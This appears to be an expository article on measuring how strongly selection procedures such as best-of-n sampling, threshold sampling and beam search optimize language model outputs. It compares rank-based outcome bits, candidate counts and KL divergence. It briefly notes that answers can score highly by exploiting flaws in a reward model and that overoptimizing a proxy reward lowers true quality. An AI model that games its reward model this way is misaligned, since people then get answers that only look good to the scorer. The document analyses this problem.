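# Measuring optimization in language model outputs by how their outcomes rank

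## How language model outputs are sampled, scored and selected

A large language model generates text by repeated random choice, so one prompt can lead to many different answers, some better than others. Instead of accepting the first answer, users can usually draw several and keep the best, continue drawing until one is good enough, or steer the text toward a high score while it is being generated. Each of these procedures optimizes the output, in the sense that it makes a good answer more likely than plain sampling would. One proposed measure of the strength of this optimization is the negative logarithm of the share of possible outputs that are at least as good as the one obtained. Other measures are based on the number of candidates tried, how far the procedure shifts the probabilities of the outputs, or how much better the result is.

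### Probabilities of tokens and answers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a four-word vocabulary, the next word after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token.

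The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" then has a probability of 0.77, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 200 tokens has a probability of about seven in ten billion. A dull answer can be just as improbable as a brilliant one, so the improbability of an exact string doesn't indicate quality. A measure of optimization therefore needs some way of grouping answers, for example by how good they are.

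The probabilities for each token depend on the text before it, so the user can change them by changing the prompt. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a likely token, and "Darwin" a likely one after that. Chat systems generally also put a system prompt before the user's text, such as an instruction to answer concisely, which changes the probabilities too.

The other is the temperature. The network outputs a score for each token, and the program divides these scores by the temperature, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95, and at 10 the four words in the example are almost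 equally likely. If "that" were the best continuation, plain sampling would pick it about once in 12 tries at temperature 1 and once in 50 at temperature 0.5.

How unusual an answer is depends on the prompt and temperature, so measuring it requires fixing both. The *base model* is the language model together with its prompt and sampling settings, and its unselected outputs serve as the point of comparison. (Textbooks, including Jurafsky and Martin's, often use the term more narrowly, for a network that has completed only its first stage of training.) *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling at a given temperature itself solves an optimization problem, which trades high token scores against a spread of probability over many tokens. The solution favors text that is already probable under the model, which need not be correct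 or useful. Because the temperature is part of the base model, its effect is included in the starting point and does not count toward the measured optimization.

### Reward models and verifiers

For many requests no mechanical test separates good answers from bad ones, so developers train a second model to predict what people would prefer. This is a *reward model*, and its output is a single number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

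1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An output that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Such scores are of little use for comparing answers to different prompts. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) found that the median score varied widely across 100 prompts, even though the same model did the scoring. One remedy is to replace each score with the probability that a fresh sample from the same language model, on the same prompt, would score lower. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) does this and describes the result as a win rate. The win rate runs from 0 to 1 whatever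 the original scale, and it keeps the order of the answers but discards the distances between their scores.

A reward model also only approximates the judgment that people care about. In a post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target), OpenAI calls the reward model a proxy and warns against optimizing it too much. An answer with a very high score may be excellent or may exploit a flaw in the scoring.

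Some tasks permit a direct check. A test suite runs a program, a proof checker goes through a proof, and a script compares the final number in a math problem with the known solution. A check that passes or fails an output is called a *verifier*. Jurafsky and Martin point out that formal constraints make almost any task checkable in this way, for example by requiring an essay to have more than 30 sentences and contain three given keywords. This checks the essay's form but not its content. A verifier sorts answers into two classes, and all answers in the same class are tied. Researchers also use the word for a trained model that predicts whether a solution is correct, which Lambert traces to early work on grade-school math. Such a model can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model, so it is clearer to call it a reward model.

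### An answer that beats 63 in 64

Suppose a user wants a paragraph explaining why the Moon has phases. The base model is a language model given this prompt and sampled at temperature 1. A reward model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the answer selected for the user scores 90. Without selection, 63 in 64 of the base model's answers score below 90, so the selected answer's win rate is 63/64, or about 0.984.

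The user could have obtained this answer in several ways. The simplest is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers independently from the base model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, and Lambert notes that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. OpenAI tested best-of-n sampling on WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web. It reports that picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring outputs), perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even picking the best of four gave a significant gain in human preference.

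For any given n, the result depends heavily on luck. A single draw has a 1 in 64 chance of scoring 90 or more on the Moon question. The chance that at least one of n draws does so is 1 − (63/64)^n, which is 6% for n = 4 and 63.5% for n = 64. More than a third of best-of-64 runs therefore fail to reach 90, a score that a lucky best-of-4 run can achieve. The result also depends on the quality of the scoring. Extra draws make the candidates more likely to include a correct solution, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that they do not ensure that the selection will pick it.

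A second procedure fixes a score in advance and takes the first sample that reaches it. With the threshold at 90, the user needs 64 draws on average, but the number varies widely. About half of all runs end within 44 draws, and about 4% need more than 200. Kalayci and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a version of the Pandora's Box problem, in which a player pays to open each box and finds a random prize inside. If the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to stop at the score where the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost. On the win-rate scale, the expected gain over a win rate of t is (1 − t)²/2, so the user should stop at 63/64 if a draw costs 1/8192 of the distance from the worst answer to the best. In practice nobody knows the distribution beforehand, so the version that Kalayci and colleagues tested learns it during sampling. It matched the scores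 of best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer draws on average.

Drawing answers one at a time keeps the user waiting, so Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. Their program draws the second batch only if the best score so far is below a threshold, and the threshold is lower when the first batch took longer. The same request can therefore produce more candidates on a quiet server than on a busy one, which can affect any measure based on the number of candidates.

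The remaining procedure scores answers before they are finished. In *beam search*, the program extends each of a few partial answers in several ways, scores the extensions, keeps the best few and repeats. One experiment in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four partial solutions to math problems and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways, which gave 16, 32 or 48 candidates at every step. The scores came from a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. In the version described in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), the search returns the completed answer with the highest accumulated score. Other searches follow a single partial answer or explore a tree of them, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) catalogs examples.

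The number of candidates a search has tried is ambiguous, because it could count either scored fragments or finished answers. For example, a search might score 48 extensions at each of ten steps, for a total of 480 fragments, but produce only four finished answers. The search discards most of the fragments before they become answers.

### Bits, nats and divergence

Shares such as one in 64 are easier to handle as logarithms. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, which corresponds to one *bit*. Six heads in a row have probability 1/64, or six bits. In general, an event of probability p corresponds to −log₂ p bits, so each further bit halves the probability. Bits add when the probabilities of independent events multiply, so three heads (three bits) followed by three more (another three bits) make six bits.

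When the logarithm is natural instead of base 2, the unit is the *nat*. One nat is about 1.443 bits and corresponds to a probability of 1/e, about 0.37. Six bits are about 4.16 nats. Work on reward models often reports nats. An event of ten bits happens once in 1,024 trials, while an event of ten nats happens about once in 22,000.

Bits can also express how far one whole distribution lies from another. The usual quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. Take each possible outcome, divide its new probability by its old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. With P for the old distribution and Q for the new one,

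KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / P(y)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. Let P be a fair coin and Q a bent coin that lands heads three times in four. Heads has become 1.5 times as probable and contributes 0.75 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.439. Tails has become half as probable and contributes 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or −0.25. The divergence is the sum, 0.189 bits. It is zero if the coin stays fair and one bit if the coin always lands heads. The order matters too: measured from the bent coin to the fair one, the divergence is 0.208 bits.

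For language models, P is the base model's distribution of outputs and Q is the distribution after selection. If the user takes the first answer about the Moon that scores 90 or more, every answer in that group becomes 64 times as probable, and every other answer becomes impossible. The log ratio is six bits for each answer that can still occur, so its average, the KL divergence, is also six bits. OpenAI uses this kind of example to introduce KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The divergence is a property of the selection procedure and cannot be calculated from a single answer, because one answer does not determine Q.

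Someone who has only the answer about the Moon, its score and access to the base model can establish that one in 64 base samples scores at least as high. Someone who watched the user get the answer may also know whether it was the first draw, the best of 100 or the result of a long beam search. A list of the other scores may show whether ordinary answers get 40 points or 89. Which of these facts should a measure of optimization depend on, and how much optimization does the answer show?

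## The case for ranking the outcome against chance

The simplest answer is that only the result should count. On this view, the paragraph about the Moon is judged by how high it ranks and how often chance alone would have done as well, whether it was a lucky first draw or the product of a long search. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed this measure for any optimizer, including human beings, chess programs and natural selection.

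### Yudkowsky's definition

The definition needs two inputs, a *ranking* and a *baseline distribution*. The ranking orders the possible outcomes from worse to better. It may contain ties, and it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The baseline distribution gives each outcome the probability it would have without the optimization being measured. If there are finitely many outcomes and nothing favors any of them, counting them is enough to find their probabilities.

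To score an outcome, add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including the outcome itself. The total is the *better-or-equal share*, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the number of *outcome bits*:

outcome bits of x = −log₂ P(a baseline outcome ranks at least as high as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of getting one at least that good is 2/8, which equals two bits of optimization. The best outcome would score three bits and the worst zero, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

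For the Moon question, the base model provides the baseline distribution and the reward model ranks the answers. One in 64 unselected answers scores 90 or more, so the selected answer has six outcome bits. It doesn't matter how unlikely its exact wording is, because the share includes every answer that scores at least as well.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone who shuffled a book's letters at random would need vastly more than a trillion attempts to match a Shakespeare play. A one-in-a-million result has 19.9 bits, according to *Optimization*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. Bits from independent tasks add, so two one-in-64 answers to unrelated prompts total 12 bits.

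### Absolute and relative bits

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, restates the definition for systems that change over time. In one of his examples, space probes land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. The ranking puts lower positions ahead of higher ones, although nothing in the crater has a preference. Altair treats a ranking as just a criterion that the person measuring supplies.

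He calls Yudkowsky's quantity the *absolute optimization* of a state. A state at the 50th percentile has one bit of optimization, and a state at the 75th has two. The ranking has to be consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and cover every pair of states. If two states couldn't be compared, there would be no way to tell whether to count one among the states at least as good as the other.

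Ties cause no such trouble, as Altair shows with three coin flips ranked by the number of heads:

| Heads | Sequences | Better-or-equal share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 |

Each of the three sequences with two heads gets only one bit because the other two count as equally good. Breaking the tie arbitrarily, say by preferring early heads, would lift one to second place out of eight and give it two bits. Verifiers produce many ties. If one in 64 programs passes a test suite, every passing program gets six bits, regardless of how elegant the code is.

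Altair's *relative optimization* is the difference in absolute bits between two states. Suppose the user starts with a median answer about the Moon and has the model revise it until it scores 90. The better-or-equal share falls from 1/2 to 1/64, a gain of five relative bits. A revision that took the answer back to the median would lose those five bits, and leaving the answer unchanged would gain zero. The gains from successive revisions add up to the gain from the first version to the last.

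Leading to a better state does not raise a state's own rank. In Altair's other example, a rocket carries samples from the planet to Earth, and until the samples arrive, they rank no higher than samples lost in an explosion. Likewise, a promising half-finished answer has no outcome bits of its own unless the ranking covers unfinished answers.

### Reasons to look only at the result

Readers of Yudkowsky's post soon complained that the measure ignores effort. One pointed out that it contains no reference to the number of trials. Another compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, although the task seems much harder.

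Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the solution at once. It would be harder than the song for someone who submits random strings to a tester without knowing how it works. Difficulty therefore depends on who is searching and how, unlike the better-or-equal share for a fixed ranking and baseline. He suggested treating what humans find impressive as a more complicated notion built on that share.

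This independence lets anyone with a language model's answer, the ranking and the base model score the answer, even if no record exists of how the user got it. The drawback is that luck counts as optimization. A single unselected draw has a one in 64 chance of reaching six bits, and it would then score the same as an equally ranked answer found by a long search. To measure a procedure instead of an answer, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over all the outcomes the procedure might produce. The average distinguishes a strong procedure from a lucky one, but calculating it requires many runs or a model of the procedure.

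The measure also has the advantage of needing no scale of value. Altair writes that "we do not need any concept of how much better or worse" one state is than another. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he explains that these differences do matter when choosing between gambles. Suppose five states are ranked A < B < C < D < E. One gamble gives B with probability 30% and D with 70%, and the other gives A with 40% and E with 60%. The ranking alone can't settle which gamble is better, because the answer depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. An agent that has to pick actions with uncertain results therefore needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but someone measuring a result that has already occurred does not.

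Ranking suits reward models because their scores have no fixed meaning across prompts. Doubling every score, or squaring it if all are positive, leaves the outcome bits unchanged. An answer scoring 90 on one prompt and an answer scoring 55 on another can both have six bits. The distances between scores that ranking discards may still matter for other purposes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that keeps them.

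Yudkowsky also describes the number as how surprised one would be by the event if there were no optimization processes around. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates this with a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would end up tidy with a probability of 1 in 2,048, so a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimization by the robot. Another commenter worried that someone who understood the robot perfectly would feel no surprise, and that the optimization would then disappear. Altair answered that the surprise is calculated as if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer actually believes.

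The robot's defender added that we could replace the supposition with a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This is laborious with a real room, and people may disagree about what would have happened anyway. With a language model, it is easy to run the same prompt at the same settings without selection, though people can also dispute whether that is the right comparison.

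### What an unselected sample scores

Statisticians use the same formula. A p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed, if a hypothesis and its background assumptions are correct. In *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, Rafi and Greenland (2020) recommend converting it to an S-value, −log₂ p, and comparing this to getting that many heads in a row from a fair coin. The S-value is the number of outcome bits if the hypothesis is that an answer is an unselected sample from the base model and "more extreme" means higher-ranked.

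The comparison also gives the scores to expect without optimization. Rafi and Greenland state the standard requirement that a valid p-value be equally likely to take any value from zero to one if the hypothesis is true. The better-or-equal share of an unselected answer behaves the same way if there are no ties and no single answer has much of the probability. Half of all unselected answers then have a share of 1/2 or less, so the median score is one bit. The chance of scoring at least b bits is 2^−b, and the mean score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits (one nat). The mean exceeds the median because a few lucky samples score very high.

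A score of one bit is therefore not evidence of optimization. Adding scores also adds their offsets, so unselected answers to 100 independent prompts total 144 bits on average, which someone who expected zero could mistake for a great deal of optimization. Ties reduce the offset. When one in 64 programs passes a test suite, an unselected program scores six bits with probability 1/64 and zero otherwise, for a mean of 0.09 bits.

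Altair notices this in a footnote, where he calls one bit in some sense the "default" amount of optimization. He isn't sure how he feels about it, since intuitively an average state should have zero bits and the worst state a negative number. He keeps the definition because he expects relative bits to be what people care about. He compares this to voltage, which is meaningful only between two points, although it is convenient to call one of them zero.

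Relative bits remove the offset. If a user replaces one unselected answer with another, the change is as likely to be negative as positive, and it averages zero. Luck can still produce a high score, since the second answer beats the first by five bits or more in about one of 64 such swaps. Relative bits also require a starting point, which someone who has only the finished paragraph doesn't have. The median unselected answer is a reasonable substitute, and using it subtracts one bit from every score. The answer about the Moon then has five bits, a median answer has zero, and the worst possible answer has minus one, which is close to Altair's intuition.

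### Surprise as evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky also concluded from the surprise reading that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Evidence for one hypothesis over another depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the actual outcome under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The better-or-equal share also counts better outcomes that did not occur, and it uses only the hypothesis of no optimization.

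The commenter's example was an optimizer known to achieve at least 100 bits whenever it is present. An outcome of ten bits would then be evidence that the optimizer is absent, even though an outcome at least that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

Best-of-n sampling shows the same effect with exact numbers. Suppose there are no ties, and an answer has a better-or-equal share of p. The best of n draws can land at this rank in n ways, since any of the draws may be the one that does so, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Compared with a single unselected draw, the likelihood ratio is

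n(1 − p)^(n−1).

For the answer about the Moon, p is 1/64. The ratio for best-of-64 is about 24, so the answer is moderately good evidence that someone picked the best of 64 draws instead of taking the first. The ratio for best-of-1,000 is about 1/6,800, so the answer is strong evidence against best-of-1,000, which nearly always does much better than six bits.

The ratio is at most 24 for any n. It would reach 64 if the user had decided to take the first answer that scored 90 or more, since that rule makes every answer in the top group 64 times as probable. But the threshold would have to match the score the answer happened to get, and an observer who assumes that it does is fitting the hypothesis to the result.

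Statisticians have worked out general limits of this kind. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the Vovk-Sellke bound, −1/(e p ln p), which is the largest likelihood ratio within a standard family of alternatives that favor small values of p. At ten bits, the bound is about 54 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 on a naive reading. The limit depends on the family, and best-of-n can reach about 377 to 1 at ten bits. At the conventional significance threshold of p = 0.05, or 4.3 bits, the Vovk-Sellke bound is only about 2.5 to 1. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) warns that results that just reach this threshold are not very strong evidence.

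The objection succeeds against the claim about evidence. The commenter allowed that the inference would work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but few real procedures are like that. Rafi and Greenland make the same point about S-values, which measure information against the tested hypothesis, not in support of it. Outcome bits can still describe how rare a result is under the baseline, but inferring what produced the result also requires knowing what the suspected optimizer would usually achieve.

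### Rankings chosen in hindsight

Another objection is that, if any ordering is allowed, one can always choose an ordering that puts the actual outcome on top. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 would then score about 30 bits, even if it were nonsense. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* observes that anyone can be understood as optimizing really hard for exactly what they are doing.

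Yudkowsky himself asked how anyone could know that a mind didn't want the exact random-looking string that 30 coin flips produced. His answer, based on message length, is that describing a mind's goals and power is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens by more than the length it adds. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so stating the goal as "this exact string" adds as many bits as it saves.

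Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, gives a fuller reply based on Bayes' theorem. He starts from a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing this sequence, the same as for any other sequence of 20 flips. But 20 heads suggests a rival hypothesis that was at least somewhat plausible beforehand, that the coin always lands heads. If one coin in 1,000 always landed heads, the odds after 20 heads would be about 1,050 to 1 in favor of this hypothesis.

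One could likewise imagine a coin rigged to produce exactly a given jumbled sequence, but there are about a million possible jumbles. If one coin in 1,000 were rigged, and the rigged coins were spread evenly over all the sequences, the prior probability of a coin rigged for that particular jumble would be about one in a billion. The flips favor that coin over a fair one by a factor of about a million, but the odds would still be 999 to 1 in favor of the fair coin. Altair argues that made-to-fit rankings fail in the same way, because their prior probability is tiny.

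Altair suggests assigning the priors by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A sequence of coin flips that matches the binary digits of pi may look random, but it would count as a pattern because a short program generates it. This suggestion explains why rankings made in hindsight deserve little credit, but it doesn't give a usable number, because no general procedure can compute the length and it depends somewhat on the programming language. Altair also proposes testing whether the process still achieves the same goal in other environments, and looking inside it for an explicit criterion or for sensors and actuators that would let it steer.

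He adds that the problem seldom arises in practice, since people who measure optimization usually have a goal in mind. For language models, the evaluator can choose the reward model or test suite before seeing the answer. The risk is greater when the evaluator has several scoring rules to choose from. If they try 32 rules on an unselected answer and report the best result, the chance of finding at least six bits can be as high as 32/64, or one half. Subtracting log₂ 32, or five bits, corrects for the choice and reduces a six-bit score to one bit.

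## The case for counting candidates or measuring divergence

A lucky first draw and an equally good answer from a long search have the same number of outcome bits. This bothers some readers. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's September 2008 post *Optimization*, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if nobody counts evaluations, time or other resources. Researchers studying language models more often measure the search itself, either by the number of candidates or by how far the procedure moves the distribution of outputs.

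### Power and effort

One of Yudkowsky's critics compared programs searching landscapes in which higher points rank better. To the critic, a program that climbs the only hill seems less powerful than one that finds the highest peak among many, even if a random point is equally unlikely to be as high in either landscape. Yudkowsky, replying under *Measuring Optimization Power*, called this an attempt to measure how much effort something takes. He added that a program can now play provably correct checkers, so the critic's reasoning seemed to imply that playing checkers requires no optimization power.

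A later commenter distinguished optimization *power* from *effort*. Power describes a mind's effects on the world as an observer sees them, regardless of how the mind searches. Effort, which some people call optimization pressure, depends heavily on the particular searcher, as a program's running time does.

Yudkowsky did want to account for efficiency, but he called it intelligence. In *Optimization*, he suggested measuring a system's intelligence by dividing its optimization power by the resources it uses. He was responding to a proposal to rate AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He compared this to measuring programmers' output by lines of code, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a mistake because lines of code should be counted as a resource used. By Yudkowsky's standard, natural selection has great optimization power but little intelligence,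 because it uses vastly more time and material than human engineers do.

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay on the concept of optimization, points out that dividing bits by resources requires a single unit for all the resources. The ratio also falls as blind sampling finds better answers, because bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of draws. A six-bit answer takes 64 draws on average, or 0.094 bits per draw, and a ten-bit answer takes 1,024, or 0.0098 bits per draw. A median answer from a single draw, with no selection, scores higher than both, at one bit per draw. The ratio is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods that reach the same result. Alternatively, one can fix the resources in advance and compare the results, since an exhaustive search achieves little in ten minutes.

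### Counting candidates

When a user selects among sampled answers, the obvious way to measure effort is to count the candidates. *Count bits* are the base-2 logarithm of that number, so each doubling adds one bit. The best of 64 has six count bits and the best of 1,024 has ten. That many binary digits are enough to identify the selected candidate, so count bits also limit how much information the selection can add.

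Counting candidates has the great advantage of needing no model of the outcomes. Whoever ran the search knows n, even without a ranking, the base model's probabilities or the distribution of scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, build their theory on this count. In their framework, a learner draws samples from the base model and scores them with a reward model, and its efficiency depends on the total number of samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) likewise treats n as a budget the user must choose.

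The count also limits how much selection can raise an answer's probability. A procedure can return an answer only if it is among the draws, and an answer of probability p appears in n draws with probability at most np. No selection rule can therefore make an answer more than n times as probable as before. The KL divergence averages the logs of these probability ratios, so it never exceeds the count bits.

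The divergence can be far smaller than the number of bits given by counting candidates. Someone who draws 64 answers and picks one blindly has used six bits by that count, but the distribution of answers is unchanged. In beam search, it is unclear whether to count fragments or finished answers. The count also does not measure improvement from training, because the improved model gives its better answers on the first draw.

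### Distance from the base model

KL divergence applies to all these cases. In OpenAI's 2022 post on Goodhart's law, Hilton and Gao use the average true reward of the new outputs to measure how well a procedure has optimized, while the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". The divergence doesn't require a ranking. Keeping the first answer about the Moon that scores 90 or more had a divergence of six bits, and the same reasoning applies to keeping the first sample that falls in any chosen set.

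Call the set S, and let s be the probability that the base model's output falls in it. An answer y in S can be the one the user keeps on the first draw, on the second after one miss, on the third after two misses, and so on. Its new probability is the sum

P(y) + (1 − s)P(y) + (1 − s)²P(y) + … = P(y)/s.

Every answer in S has become 1/s times as probable, so the divergence is

KL = −log s.

If S contains the answers that reach a given score, this divergence equals the outcome bits of an answer exactly at that score. If S instead contains the answers that mention Galileo, and one in 1,024 answers does, the divergence is ten bits whether or not the mention improves the answer. No procedure that always produces an answer in S can have a lower divergence, because its divergence is −log s plus its divergence from the distribution just derived, and the second term can't be negative.

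Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure *rewind-and-repeat* and show how to estimate its divergence from the number of draws alone. If the first success comes on draw M, the estimate in nats is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

or zero if the first draw succeeds. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^k. Adding up (1 − s)^k/k over all k gives −ln s, so the estimate is correct on average. A single run is a rough guide, however. With s = 1/64 the true divergence is 4.16 nats, but a success on draw 64 gives 4.73 and a lucky first draw gives zero.

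To measure how far a trained model has diverged from the old one, developers can sample answers from the new model, compute each answer's log probability under both models, and average the differences. This puts training and selection on the same scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning optimized more slowly than best-of-n for a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls the divergence "optimization effort". Its formula for performance as a function of this effort fits experiments with an R² of 97 to 99% and holds for different optimization procedures. Developers also watch the divergence because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert.

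A model can have a small KL divergence from a base model and still take a lot of computation to match by sampling from the base model and selecting the best answer. Suppose a better model gives a 1% probability to a proof that the base model produces once in a million tries, and the two models otherwise behave alike. The KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits, because the proof is rare in both. But the better model is 10,000 times as likely to produce the proof, so matching it by selection takes at least 10,000 draws per answer, or 13.3 count bits. Sriraman and Block use a different divergence to relate one model's quality to the number of samples needed from another. It measures how much of the better model's probability exceeds M times the base model's, for a chosen number M.

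### The formula for best-of-n

The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula if there are no ties and no single answer has much of the probability. The earlier likelihood ratio for best-of-n, n(1 − p)^(n−1), becomes nu^(n−1) in terms of an answer's win rate u. This is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves in more general terms. Since the win rates of unselected answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is also the density of the winner's win rate. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

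KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

The average of ln u is the integral of nu^(n−1) ln u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. The result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The divergence is zero for a single draw, 0.64 nats for the best of four and 3.17 nats for the best of 64. The last figure equals 4.58 bits, compared with six bits from counting candidates. The two measures differ because the best of n draws can fall outside the top 1/n of answers. The difference approaches one nat as n grows.

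To reach 10 nats, ln n must be about 11, which makes n about 59,874 (OpenAI gives around 60,000). Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per answer, so best-of-n is practical only for small amounts of optimization. OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization before true quality began to fall. It cautioned that "not all nats are equal", because at small divergences best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

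### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, because a language model's outputs are discrete. Researchers had long treated it as exact. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, used it to calculate the "degree of optimization".

Their proof represents each possible output as an interval on the line from 0 to 1. The intervals are ordered from lowest score to highest, and each is as wide as its output's base probability. Best-of-n is then equivalent to choosing n random points on the line and returning the output whose interval contains the rightmost point. The formula gives the KL divergence for the position of that point. The user sees only which interval the point fell in, and discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence for the output is at most the formula's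 value.

The formula can greatly overstate the divergence. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n selects the better output unless all n draws are the worse one, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^−n. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, but the formula grows without limit. The same problem arises with verifiers. If one in 64 programs passes a test suite and the user draws 1,000, the selected program almost certainly passes. If the user breaks ties at random, the divergence is six bits, but the formula gives 8.5.

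For long answers the correction is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for the best of 64 is at most 0.008 nats. But when they tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found a clear gap even when n was about 20.

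Their replacement estimate also uses the base probability of the selected answer, ε. Let q = (1 − ε)^n, the chance that n draws would all miss this answer. The estimate in nats is

q [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/ε].

When n draws are unlikely to include the answer, q is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the old formula. When they would almost certainly include it, q is close to zero and the estimate is close to −ln ε. For the two-output example with n = 64, this gives the correct 0.69 nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with the conjecture. A single estimate can be far off if the outcome depends on whether one rare, high-scoring answer is drawn.

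The number of candidates also bounds the win rate of best-of-n against a fresh sample from the base model. The comparison is equivalent to drawing n + 1 answers, reserving one at random as the opponent and taking the best of the others. Without ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1 and the win rate is n/(n + 1), or 98.5% for the best of 64. Ties can only lower the win rate, because each counts as half a win. In the two-output example, it never exceeds 75%.

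Which of two procedures is more efficient can depend on whether we count candidates or measure divergence. Taking the first answer in the top 1/64 and, without ties, taking the best of 173 both have a divergence of six bits. The first wins 99.2% of the time and needs 64 draws on average, while best-of-173 wins 99.4% of the time but needs almost three times as many draws. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that best-of-n gives better results for a given divergence while rewind-and-repeat gives better results for a given amount of computation.

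### Soft best-of-n and its successors

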